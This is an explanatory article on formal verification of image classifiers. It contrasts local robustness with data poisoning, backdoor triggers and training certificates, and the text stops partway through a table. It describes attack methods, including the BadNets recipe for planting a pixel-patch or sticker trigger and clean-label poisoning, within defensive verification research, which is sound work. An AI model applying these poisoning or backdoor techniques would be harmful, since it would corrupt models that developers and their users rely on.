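# Local robustness and data poisoning as separate security properties of neural networks

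## Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and formal verification

An attacker can make a neural network give wrong answers by altering its input or its training data. Security researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the tampering with training data a poisoning attack. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of programs instead of testing them on samples, came to neural networks mainly through adversarial examples. Its tools usually check local robustness, which means that every input within a stated distance of one given input receives the same label. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) tried to fit most definitions of robustness into one scheme but left out data poisoning. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) still described earlier verification work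 as overwhelmingly about attacks on individual inputs. A proof of local robustness does not show that the training data were clean, so protection against poisoning needs separate checks.

### A classifier and the training that produces it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the picture is a list of 784 brightness values (28 × 28 pixels) and the label is one of the digits 0 to 9. The classifier is therefore a function f from lists of numbers to labels. Inside it, layers of simple units work in sequence. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, layer i turns the values a_{i−1} of the layer before it into

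a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i),

where the weights w_i and the biases b_i are fixed numbers and φ is a simple function that acts on each value separately. A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z): a positive value passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The last layer gives one score per label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score.

All the weights and biases together form a long list of numbers, θ, usually just called "the weights". Training is the procedure that finds them. It starts from a dataset D of inputs x_i with correct labels z_i and looks for the θ that makes the total error on those examples small:

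θ* = argmin over θ of Σ L(F_θ(x_i), z_i).

Here F_θ(x_i) stands for the network's scores on example i, and the loss L measures how far those scores are from the correct label. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of useful size, so training programs use heuristics to find a good θ rather than the best one. For what follows, we can treat training as a single function A, with θ = A(D). After training, θ stays fixed, and developers usually judge the result by its accuracy on labelled examples kept out of D.

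### What the attacker touches, and when

An adversarial example arises after deployment. The attacker leaves θ unchanged, takes an input x that the classifier labels correctly, and looks for a similar input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The change can be too small for a person to notice, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also includes visible changes, such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. In a case that the taxonomy cites, researchers examined 4,600 samples on which a commercial detector of phishing pages was uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. In all these cases, the attack affects only the altered input,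 because f has not changed.

In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker adds, removes or alters training examples, so the developer unknowingly runs A on a different dataset D′ and gets different weights. Any later prediction may then differ, even on inputs that nobody has altered. Systems that keep learning from what users send them are the most exposed. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam classifier so that other malicious mail would get past it.

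Some attackers poison training data only to lower a model's accuracy, which NIST calls availability poisoning. One early attack on spam filters used training emails that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, which led the filter to block legitimate mail as well. Developers can usually notice this kind of poisoning because the ordinary accuracy figures fall.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's prediction on one or a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance. An attacker who controls the labels can insert several mislabeled examples. Most research studies the harder "clean-label" case, in which the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels. The attacker does not alter the chosen inputs at deployment, and the attack is hard to detect from overall accuracy because so few predictions change.

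A model with a backdoor handles ordinary inputs normally but gives the attacker's chosen label to inputs that contain a trigger, which is a fixed change such as a small patch of pixels. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because the attacker plants the response during training and later adds the trigger to an input. When the trigger is used, the attack looks much like an adversarial example, except that the attacker has already prepared the model's weights and can reuse the same trigger on many different inputs without further work on each.

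### BadNets

The picture to keep in mind is a handwritten digit with a small white square in its bottom right corner. The poisoned network labels clean digits correctly, and it labels almost any digit with the square as 7. Sun and colleagues built this example with the recipe from *BadNets*, which NIST's taxonomy credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack. In their four digit networks the square had an attack success rate of 98.9% or more. (The attack success rate is the share of test inputs that receive the target label once the trigger is in place.)

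Gu and colleagues copied a random fraction of the training images, put the trigger on each copy, gave the copies the labels that the attacker wanted and added them to the training set. They then trained the network without changing its architecture. For digit images, the trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean images. They ran the single-pixel attack once for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained only on clean images, and in some runs it was slightly lower. On images with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time.

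BadNets then tests the attack on photographs of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. When a real Post-it note was stuck on a stop sign and photographed, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

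A user who tests such a network on clean images will find nothing wrong with it, which is the main reason to want something stronger than testing. However, the experiment gives the attacker a lot of power. Gu and colleagues assumed that the user outsources all training to another company, so the attacker could poison any number of images and even change the training settings. They report success when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set, but an outsider adding images to someone else's collection might never reach that share. Any guarantee against poisoning therefore has to state a poisoning budget, which specifies how many training examples an attacker may change and by how much.

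### Verification queries and their answers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network or to find a counterexample. Dreossi and colleagues describe the task in the usual terms of formal methods: a system, here the network with its fixed weights; an environment, here the adversary who chooses the inputs; and a specification that says what counts as correct. In practice the user writes a query with two parts, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. For local robustness at an input x the query reads

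for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, such as the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the radius the user wants to cover.

The verifier returns one of three results. "Proven" means that the condition holds for every allowed input, including those nobody has tested. "Counterexample" comes with a specific allowed input that violates the condition, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its method was too imprecise to decide.

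A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed by working with an over-approximation, a set that contains all of the network's real outputs and is easier to compute than the exact set.

For example, a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output y. This sum equals the absolute value of x, so y lies between 0 and 1. A quick verifier that bounds each unit separately calculates a range of 0 to 1 for each unit, and therefore a range of 0 to 2 for y. The range for y is an over-approximation because the verifier doesn't account for the fact that the two units are never positive together.

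- If the query asks for y ≤ 2.5, the quick verifier answers "proven", and rightly, because even the inflated range stays below 2.5.
- If the query asks for y ≤ 1.5, the property is true, but the inflated range reaches 2 and the answer is "unknown". A complete verifier would treat x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 as separate cases, find y ≤ 1 in each, and prove it.
- If the query asks for y ≤ 0.8, the property is false, and x = 0.9 is a counterexample.

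Complete verification requires a lot of computation because it splits the problem into cases. The computation is negligible with two ReLU units, but each additional unit can double the number of cases. NIST's taxonomy lists scale and computing requirements among the main limits of formal verification for neural networks.

### What "poisoning" refers to

Terminology in this field varies. The abstract of the *VPN* preprint uses the term "data poisoning", while the published abstract uses "model poisoning". Both refer to a trigger left in a trained model, which the method searches for with a standard verifier. In NIST's taxonomy, "model poisoning" means that an attacker modifies the model itself, most often in federated learning, where many participants send updates to one shared model. It is clearer to keep "data poisoning" for attacks on training examples and "backdoor" for the behaviour that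 may result.

A backdoor can get into a model without any poisoned data. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* may also set the weights by hand. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp from the Alan Turing Institute, adds a third route, the wiring of the network. It cites an experiment in which researchers reset every weight of two backdoored networks and retrained both on clean images. The attack success rate fell below 2% for an ordinary BadNets backdoor but remained at 96.2% for a backdoor in the wiring. Even honest training can leave something close to a trigger in a model. NIST's taxonomy describes small "universal" perturbations that make a network misclassify most of the images they are added to. So a trigger in a finished model does not prove that anyone poisoned the data. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger, so the data may be poisoned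 even if the model has none.

Official texts also list the attacks separately. Vassilev and colleagues place evasion, their term for attacks with adversarial examples, at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage, with separate entries for availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures, where appropriate, against manipulated training data ("data poisoning"), manipulated pre-trained components ("model poisoning", yet another use of the term) and inputs designed to cause a mistake. This requirement covers high-risk systems and does not yet apply. It starts on 2 December 2027 for one class of these systems and on 2 August 2028 for the other, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, a news item on the amendments of July 2026.

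### Two questions about poisoning

A user worried about poisoning may want to run a trigger check, a verification query that tests whether the finished model contains a trigger of a stated shape that works on many inputs. The check takes the weights θ as given, so its result for the digit network is the same whether the network's maker poisoned the training images or edited the weights by hand.

The user may instead want to know whether a limited change to the training data could have changed a particular prediction. A training certificate guarantees that no permitted change would do so. For the digit network, it might guarantee that altering up to fifty training images could not have made the network classify one particular 3 as anything else. The weights are no longer fixed, because each permitted dataset D′ produces its own weights A(D′), and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.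 The guarantee need not involve a trigger, so it can also cover the targeted attacks that a trigger check would miss.

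## How a verifier checks local robustness

For a trained network f, an input x0 and a radius ε, the local robustness query introduced earlier becomes

for every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x) = f(x0).

The subscript ∞ means that the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single coordinate. An attacker may therefore change every pixel of an image, but none by more than the radius ε. Other distances count the changed pixels or add up all the changes. The ∞ distance is popular partly because it gives each pixel its own range, so the allowed inputs form a box. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of 39 verification methods, that a tiny radius reveals little about a network's real robustness, while a very large one includes images that should have a different label.

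A network small enough to check by hand will serve for all the methods below. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two labels, A and B. The score for A is ReLU(x1 + x2) and the score for B is ReLU(x1 − x2). The difference between them is the margin,

m = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2),

and the network answers A when m is above 0. At x0 = (0.5, 0.2) the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so m = 0.4 and the label is A. The network is robust at x0 if m stays above 0 in the whole box around it.

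### Searching for a violation

A verifier can't test every point in a box, so it negates the property and looks for a violation, which is a point x in the box with m ≤ 0. If it shows that no such point exists, the property is proved. Specifications in the standard file format for these queries also describe a counterexample, and the network is robust if no input fits the description. With ten labels there are nine margins, one for each wrong label, and a violation is a point where any of them is 0 or less.

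Most tools start with an attack that takes little compute, usually projected gradient descent. It moves the input in small steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and moves it back into the box whenever it leaves. Near x0 both sums in the toy network are positive, so m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and the attack lowers the margin by lowering x2. For ε = 0.21 it can reach (0.5, −0.01), where the scores are 0.49 and 0.51 and m = −0.02. The network outputs B at this point, which disproves robustness for this ε and settles the query.

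For ε = 0.19, the same attack reaches only (0.5, 0.01), where m = 0.02, so it finds no violation. This does not prove robustness, because there might be a violation elsewhere in the box. To rule that out, the verifier needs one of the methods that follow.

### Exact encodings

One option is to translate the whole search into a problem for a general-purpose solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) determines whether a formula that combines arithmetic with "and" and "or" has a solution. The weighted sums in a network are already linear equations. Each ReLU, with input z and output a, becomes a choice between two cases:

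(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0).

For the toy network at ε = 0.1, the formula requires 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.3. It sets z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, adds the choice above for each of the two units, and ends with the violation a1 − a2 ≤ 0. Once the solver has picked a case for every unit, only linear constraints remain, which linear programming can handle routinely. In this box z1 is at least 0.5 and z2 is at least 0.1, so both units must be in their positive case. The violation then becomes 2·x2 ≤ 0, which contradicts x2 ≥ 0.1. The formula therefore has no solution, so the network is robust at this radius.

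With k units there can be 2^k combinations of cases, and because the problem is NP-complete, researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every network. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, made the search practical for small networks. Dreossi and colleagues describe it as an extension of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to ReLUs. Reluplex lets a and z break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs the values one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Its successor, Marabou, combines this kind of search with methods for narrowing the range of each unit.

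The other exact route is mixed-integer programming, in which a solver minimises a quantity under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. At ε = 0.19 the box is 0.31 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.69 and 0.01 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.39, so z2 lies between −0.08 and 0.68. A switch δ, which must be 0 or 1, then encodes the second ReLU:

a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2, a2 ≤ 0.68·δ, a2 ≤ z2 + 0.08·(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 forces a2 = z2, and setting δ = 0 forces a2 = 0. The first unit needs no switch because z1 is always positive here. The solver minimises m and gets 0.02, which proves robustness and gives the exact worst case. The constants 0.68 and 0.08 come from the range of z2. Narrower ranges make the problem easier to solve, so tight bounds help even exact methods.

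### Interval bounds

The fastest way to get bounds is interval arithmetic, which the quick verifier in the earlier example used. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works forward through the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the highest value. A ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. This takes little more computation than running the network twice.

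At ε = 0.1, z1 lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and z2 between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on the margin m, which does not prove robustness because m must be strictly above 0. The true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because z1 reaches 0.5 only when x1 = 0.4 and z2 reaches 0.5 only when x1 = 0.6, but interval arithmetic does not account for both sums using the same x1. In a deep network, errors of this kind accumulate from layer to layer.

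Developers can partly compensate for this during training. One set of competition networks includes some trained to keep the interval bounds tight, which makes them easier to verify.

### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, two closely related methods, avoid much of this loss by storing formulas instead of numbers. For each unit they keep one linear function that is never above its output and one that is never below it. A unit whose input z is never negative in the box is simply a = z, and a unit whose input is never positive is a = 0. If z can have either sign, running from a negative l to a positive u, the unit is undecided and the verifier has to approximate:

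α·z ≤ a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper function is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The verifier works back from the margin m, layer by layer, replacing each unit with one of its two functions until only the inputs are left. To bound m from below, it uses the lower function for units that raise m and the upper function for units that reduce it.

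At ε = 0.1 both units are decided, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them. Substitution gives m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and since x2 ≥ 0.1, m ≥ 0.2. This one-line calculation settles the query that interval arithmetic could not.

At ε = 0.19 the second unit is undecided, with l = −0.08 and u = 0.68. It reduces m, so the verifier uses the upper line, which is about 0.895·z2 + 0.072. This leads to

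m ≥ 0.105·x1 + 1.895·x2 − 0.072, approximately.

Both coefficients are positive, so the bound is lowest at x1 = 0.31 and x2 = 0.01, where it is about −0.02. This is below zero even though the network is robust. The verifier can check this point by running the network on it. The real scores are 0.32 and 0.30, whereas the approximation had put the second score at 0.34. So m = 0.02, and the point is not a counterexample. The usual response to such a false alarm, as Meng and colleagues describe, is to refine the approximation and try again.

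### Branch and bound

Branch and bound does this refinement one split at a time. The verifier picks an undecided ReLU and divides the problem into one part with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The unit is decided in each part, so the linear bounds get tighter. Parts with a bound above 0 are finished. The verifier keeps splitting the others, each time on another unit, until every part is finished, an attack finds a counterexample or time runs out.

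For the toy network at ε = 0.19, the verifier needs one split, on the second ReLU. Where z2 ≥ 0, the margin m is 2·x2, which is at least 0.02. Where z2 ≤ 0, the second score is zero and the margin is x1 + x2, which is at least 0.32. The two cases cover the whole box, so m ≥ 0.02 throughout and the network is robust.

α,β-CROWN works this way, and it is named after two refinements. The α is the slope in the lower function above. Any value from 0 to 1 is sound, so the tool tunes the slopes by gradient ascent to get the best bound. This would not have helped at ε = 0.19, where only the upper line mattered. The β is a multiplier that adds the split's condition to the bound. In the part where z2 ≤ 0, adding β·z2 to the margin m for some β ≥ 0 cannot raise it, so a lower bound on m + β·z2 is also a lower bound on m. With β = 1 the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at least 0.62, nearly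 twice the 0.32 from before. The toy example did not need this improvement, but with thousands of undecided units it can avoid many further splits. Graphics processors also speed up the check because they can bound many parts at once.

A verifier can also split the input box. Cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 and then cutting the lower half at 0.405 leaves three smaller boxes, and linear bounds alone prove the property in each. This works well for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but less well for a digit image with 784 pixels.

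nnenum arrives at exact answers by another road. It pushes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer, as a geometric shape with flat sides, and cuts the shape in two where a ReLU is undecided. To save time it tries coarser shapes first and falls back on exact ones only when it must.

The table gives the lower bound that each method guarantees on the toy network's margin. At ε = 0.21, the split cannot prove robustness because the exact minimum margin is negative.

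| Radius ε | Intervals | Linear bounds | Linear bounds after splitting the second ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | no split needed | robust |
| 0.19 | −0.36 | −0.02 | 0.02 | robust |
| 0.21 | −0.44 | −0.08 | −0.02 | counterexample (0.5, −0.01) |

### What a certificate covers

A proof at ε = 0.19 establishes robustness only at the input x0 = (0.5, 0.2). The input (0.5, 0.1) also gets label A, but the same radius there allows x2 to fall to −0.09 and the label to flip. Covering a test set requires a separate query for every image, and those queries do not establish robustness at the new inputs that arrive after deployment. The proof also shows only that the label does not change within the radius, not that it is correct.

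The distance measure and the radius also limit the robustness guarantee. An attacker who changes a single pixel from black to white alters very little of the image but moves it far outside any box with a small ε. Rotating or shifting the image can do the same.

Finally, the proof holds only for one set of weights and, strictly speaking, only for exact arithmetic, not the rounded arithmetic of a real computer. If further training added a bias of 0.05 to the second unit of the toy network, the margin at (0.5, 0.01) would drop from 0.02 to −0.03. The old certificate would no longer hold, and the developer would have to run the query again.

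The verifier takes a network file, a specification file, and a time limit as input, but not the training data. The dataset D affects the result only through the weights θ = A(D), which are fixed before the verifier starts. If two developers arrive at the same weights, one from clean data and one from poisoned data, they will get the same answer to every query.

A robustness proof can hold for a prediction that an attacker has corrupted. Suppose targeted poisoning has led a network to label one image of a 3 as an 8. If the label stays 8 throughout the box around that image, the verifier will correctly report that the network is locally robust there. Some users compare f(x0) with the true label before they run the query, which would expose the error, but only for images whose true label they know.

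### The leading tools and the networks they handle

The best public comparison of verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Its organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. The organisers then rescale the points so that every benchmark carries the same weight.

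α,β-CROWN won in 2026 with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new tool that its makers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed at some distance. α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, observed that the best tools were converging on one design: linear bounds on a graphics processor, with branch and bound on top.

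nnenum finished eleventh of thirteen in 2026. It runs without a graphics processor, its team entered only part of the benchmarks, and the organisers counted 58 of its answers as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Marabou did not enter in either year, although its team contributed a benchmark.

An entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of what branch and bound adds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built it as a deliberately simple baseline that runs a gradient attack, computes linear bounds, and then stops. SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and completed 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and completed 1,982 proofs. Part of the gap in proofs may be due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. The results still fit the toy example, where an attack immediately disproved the false property, but proving the true one at ε =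 0.19 required a split.

The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs. Parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. Some VGG-16 queries let the attacker change only one pixel, which is a much smaller search than changing all of them. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. The number of undecided units matters more than the number of weights. The Relusplitter benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

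A better measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. For another benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make such proofs easier, and then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The images for four of the networks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The results for two of these networks were:

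| Largest change to any pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 steps | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8 of 255 steps | 57.19% | 35.49% |

The stronger guarantee comes with much lower ordinary accuracy, and even 8 steps is only about 3% of the brightness scale. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and for one of the wider networks the share was 14%. Current tools can therefore give guarantees for image classifiers of moderate size at small radii, particularly if the developer planned for verification from the start.

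Besides image robustness, the competition's benchmarks cover subjects such as the stability of a flight controller, the limits of a power grid and the predicted lifetime of an aircraft part. Ladner and colleagues describe 23 of the 30 benchmark sets scored in 2026, and none of those 23 contains a trigger or poisoning property. They do not describe the other seven, one of which is about malware classification.

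The file format used to be one obstacle, because its first version could not express a property that involves several runs of the same network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) adds support for such properties, which makes it easier to write a query about one trigger on many images. Meng and colleagues left triggers out of most of their survey for a more basic reason. A verifier would need to know the trigger's pattern, position and size in advance, and a proof against one pattern would not carry over to another of similar size.

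## Why poisoning needs a different specification

Someone who worries about attacks on a classifier can put three questions to a verifier, and each has its own formula. Writing the classifier as f_θ keeps its weights θ visible. Local robustness at an input x0 is the familiar query:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x0‖∞ ≤ ε, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x0).

A trigger that sends a set T of inputs to the target label t exists if

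there is a p in P such that, for every x in T, f_θ(p(x)) = t.

A training certificate for the prediction at x0 guarantees that

for every D′ in 𝒟, f_A(D′)(x0) = f_A(D)(x0).

In the trigger formula, P contains the changes the attacker can make, such as every way of overwriting a 3 × 3 square of an image, and p(x) is the image x after the change p. In the certificate, A and D are again the training procedure and the developer's dataset, and 𝒟 contains every dataset within the poisoning budget.

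The trigger formula describes the attack and the other two describe safety, so showing that a network has no trigger means proving the negation of the trigger formula: for every p in P, some x in T has f_θ(p(x)) ≠ t. Real triggers rarely work on every image, so some researchers relax "every x in T". Sun and colleagues let the trigger miss up to k images of T. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) sets a success rate, such as 90% of a test set. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) allows no misses and lets x range over a region of inputs instead of a finite list.

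### What varies and what counts as a violation

| | Local robustness | Trigger check | Training certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | the input, close to x0 | the change p, and the input x that carries it | the training data, and with them the weights |
| What stays fixed | weights, x0, radius | weights, set T, target label, shape of the trigger | x0, original data, training procedure, budget |
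| Order | for every x′ | there is a p that works for every x | for every D′ |
| A violation is | one input | one change that works across T | one dataset |
| To confirm it | run the network on that input | run the network on each changed image in T | train again, then run the new network on x0 |

Checking whether a candidate input violates local robustness takes only one run of the network, because the label at x0 is already known. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, distinguish such properties from hyperproperties, which link several runs of the same network. The absence of a shared trigger, a patch that sends multiple images to the target label, is a hyperproperty, and checking it is a case of relational verification. Finding one image that a patch sends to the target label does not show that a shared trigger exists, because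 the same patch may fail on other images.

Boetius and Leue also show how an ordinary verifier can handle hyperproperties. They place several copies of the network side by side, add a small network in front that generates all the inputs from one shared set of variables, and add another at the end that reduces the condition on the outputs to a single number. This construction fits triggers well because the shared variables can be the pixel values of the patch, which the front network pastes into every image of T. It needs one copy of the classifier per image, so 16 images make the network 16 times as large.

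The order of "there is" and "for every" also affects computational difficulty. Wurm proves that the trigger question is harder in the worst case than robustness certification. He also distinguishes questions in which an input varies from those in which the weights vary. In a weighted sum w·a, w is normally fixed and a is unknown, so the constraint is linear. If the weights vary too, the sum contains products of two unknowns, and the linear constraints used in the exact encodings no longer describe the network.

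*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing robustness certifiers can't be applied directly to certifying training, because the analysis has to follow the whole training run, including the gradients and weight updates, while the data may differ at each step. The user also has to specify which datasets the certificate must cover. The paper distinguishes bounded attacks, which change training examples or labels by a limited amount, from unbounded attacks, which insert arbitrary examples. In both cases, it assumes that the attacker knows the data, the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings.

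### Robust at every test input, with a backdoor

A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 can be perfectly robust on its test set and still have a backdoor that never fails. Let it answer A if

x1 − 0.5 + 10·ReLU(x2 − 0.9) > 0

and B otherwise. The input x2 plays the part of a corner pixel that is black in every clean image. There are four clean inputs, all with x2 = 0. Those with x1 = 0.1 and 0.2 get label B, and those with x1 = 0.8 and 0.9 get label A.

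At ε = 0.2 the attacker can raise x2 only to 0.2, so the ReLU stays at zero and only x1 affects the score. The attacker can move the inputs nearest the boundary to 0.4 and 0.6 at most, which leaves them on their original sides of 0.5, so all four inputs are robust. But if the attacker sets x2 to 1, the last term becomes 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the score becomes x1 + 0.5, which is positive for every input, so all four get label A.

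A larger radius does not help find the trigger. For the input (0.2, 0), the trigger starts to work when x2 exceeds 0.93, but the robustness query already fails once ε exceeds 0.3, because x1 can then cross 0.5. The verifier may return a counterexample such as (0.55, 0), which leaves x2 unchanged. This counterexample shows only the ordinary boundary between the two classes, which every useful classifier has.

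The verifier would find the trigger if the user changed the allowed set so that x1 stays at 0.2 and x2 can take any value from 0 to 1. Standard tools can handle this query, but a violation would not prove that the network has a backdoor.

### Fragile at every test input, without a shared trigger

Suppose instead that the network answers A if

ReLU(x2 − 1.5 + x1) + ReLU(0.5 − x2 − x1) > 0.05

and B otherwise. The test inputs are (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Both sums are zero, so both inputs get label B. Neither prediction is robust at ε = 0.1:

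| Value of x2 | Score and label when x1 = 0 | Score and label when x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1, A | 0, B |
| 0.5 (clean) | 0, B | 0, B |
| 0.6 | 0, B | 0.1, A |

With x1 = 0 the label changes only if x2 falls below 0.45, and with x1 = 1 only if x2 rises above 0.55, so no single value of x2 changes the label in both cases. Overwriting x1 doesn't help the attacker either, because the score then stays at zero for every value from 0 to 1. This network therefore has no one-pixel trigger for label A, even though a tiny change to each test input is enough to change its label.

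Here, each input x has some p that works for it, as with adversarial examples, but no single p works for every x, as a trigger would.

The result depends on the range of pixel values. If x2 could go up to 1.6, the scores would be 0.1 and 1.1 and both inputs would get label A. Pham and Sun therefore constrain every trigger pixel in their query to stay between the lowest and highest values the network accepts. Without this constraint, a verifier could report triggers that no camera or image file can produce.

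### From single images to the absence of a trigger

One method can still derive a statement about all triggers from results on separate images. An image is resistant if no patch of size s, at any position and with any permitted pixel values, makes the network classify it as the target label t. If k + 1 images in T are resistant, no patch of size s can succeed on all but k images of T.

If k + 1 images each resist every patch of size s, any such patch misses at least k + 1 images. A successful trigger can miss at most k, so no patch of that size succeeds. With 100 test images and 10 permitted misses, 11 resistant images are enough to rule out every trigger of that size for that label, without checking the other 89. Sun and colleagues use this argument as the stopping rule of their method.

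An image that already has the target label is never resistant, because a patch may repeat the pixels it covers and so leave the image unchanged. T must therefore contain at least k + 1 images with other labels. Resistance also differs from local robustness, since a patch can take an image far outside the box around it. In the backdoored toy network, both B inputs are robust at ε = 0.2 and neither is resistant. Local robustness certificates, however many there are, do not count towards the k + 1.

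The converse is false, as the fragile toy network shows. With k = 0, the argument requires one resistant image, but this network has none, because each of its two inputs can be flipped by some value of x2. The network still has no trigger, because no single value flips both inputs. When different changes flip different images, a verifier must consider several images together to prove that no trigger exists.

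Pham and Sun also connect the two properties through triggers that may differ from image to image. With such triggers, the attacker can choose a separate x′ for each x, so the order of the quantifiers no longer matters. Suppose T contains only x0, the permitted changes are those inside the box of radius ε, and every wrong label counts as a target. Then no trigger exists exactly when the network is locally robust at x0. Checking local robustness is thus a special case of checking for input-specific triggers, and Pham and Sun expect the general problem to be much harder. They exclude input-specific triggers, except for forms such as a fixed image filter, which a verifier can model as a function of the original image.

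### A prediction that depends on one training example

A training certificate can fail even when local robustness holds, and even for a very simple learner. For example, a learner can classify numbers between 0 and 1 by computing the mean of the training examples for each label and giving a new input the label with the nearer mean. If the training data are 0.1 and 0.2 for B, and 0.8 and 0.9 for A, the means are 0.15 and 0.85, so the boundary is at 0.5.

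The input 0.6 gets label A and is locally robust for every radius below 0.1. Suppose the poisoning budget lets an attacker move one training example anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing its label. If the attacker moves the training example at 0.1 to 1, the mean for B rises to 0.6 and the boundary rises to 0.725. The input 0.6 now gets label B although the input itself has not changed, so the altered dataset is a counterexample to the certificate.

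The certificate holds for the input 0.8 because altering one example can raise the boundary to at most 0.725. It fails if two examples can be altered, because moving both B examples to 0.8 makes the mean for B equal to the input.

Here the worst dataset is easy to find by hand. For a neural network, each candidate dataset would require a new training run, and there are far too many candidates to try. Sosnin and colleagues instead compute a region of weights that contains every possible training result. Their method is sound but may be incomplete, so it can fail to certify a prediction without producing any dataset that changes that prediction.

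### Does robust training make backdoors more or less likely?

The formulas allow a network to be robust and backdoored at once, but they say nothing about how often training produces one. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. At each step the training program attacks its own images and then learns from the altered versions with the original labels:

minimise over θ the sum over i of max over x′ in S(x_i) of L(F_θ(x′), z_i),

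where S(x_i) contains the permitted alterations of image i. A trigger is also an alteration of the input, so it was reasonable to hope that this would protect against backdoors.

Weng, Lee and Wu found the opposite in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all from the target class and correctly labeled, and trained one network normally and one adversarially. In the table, ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under a gradient attack.

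| Dataset | Robust accuracy, normal → adversarial training | Backdoor success, normal → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
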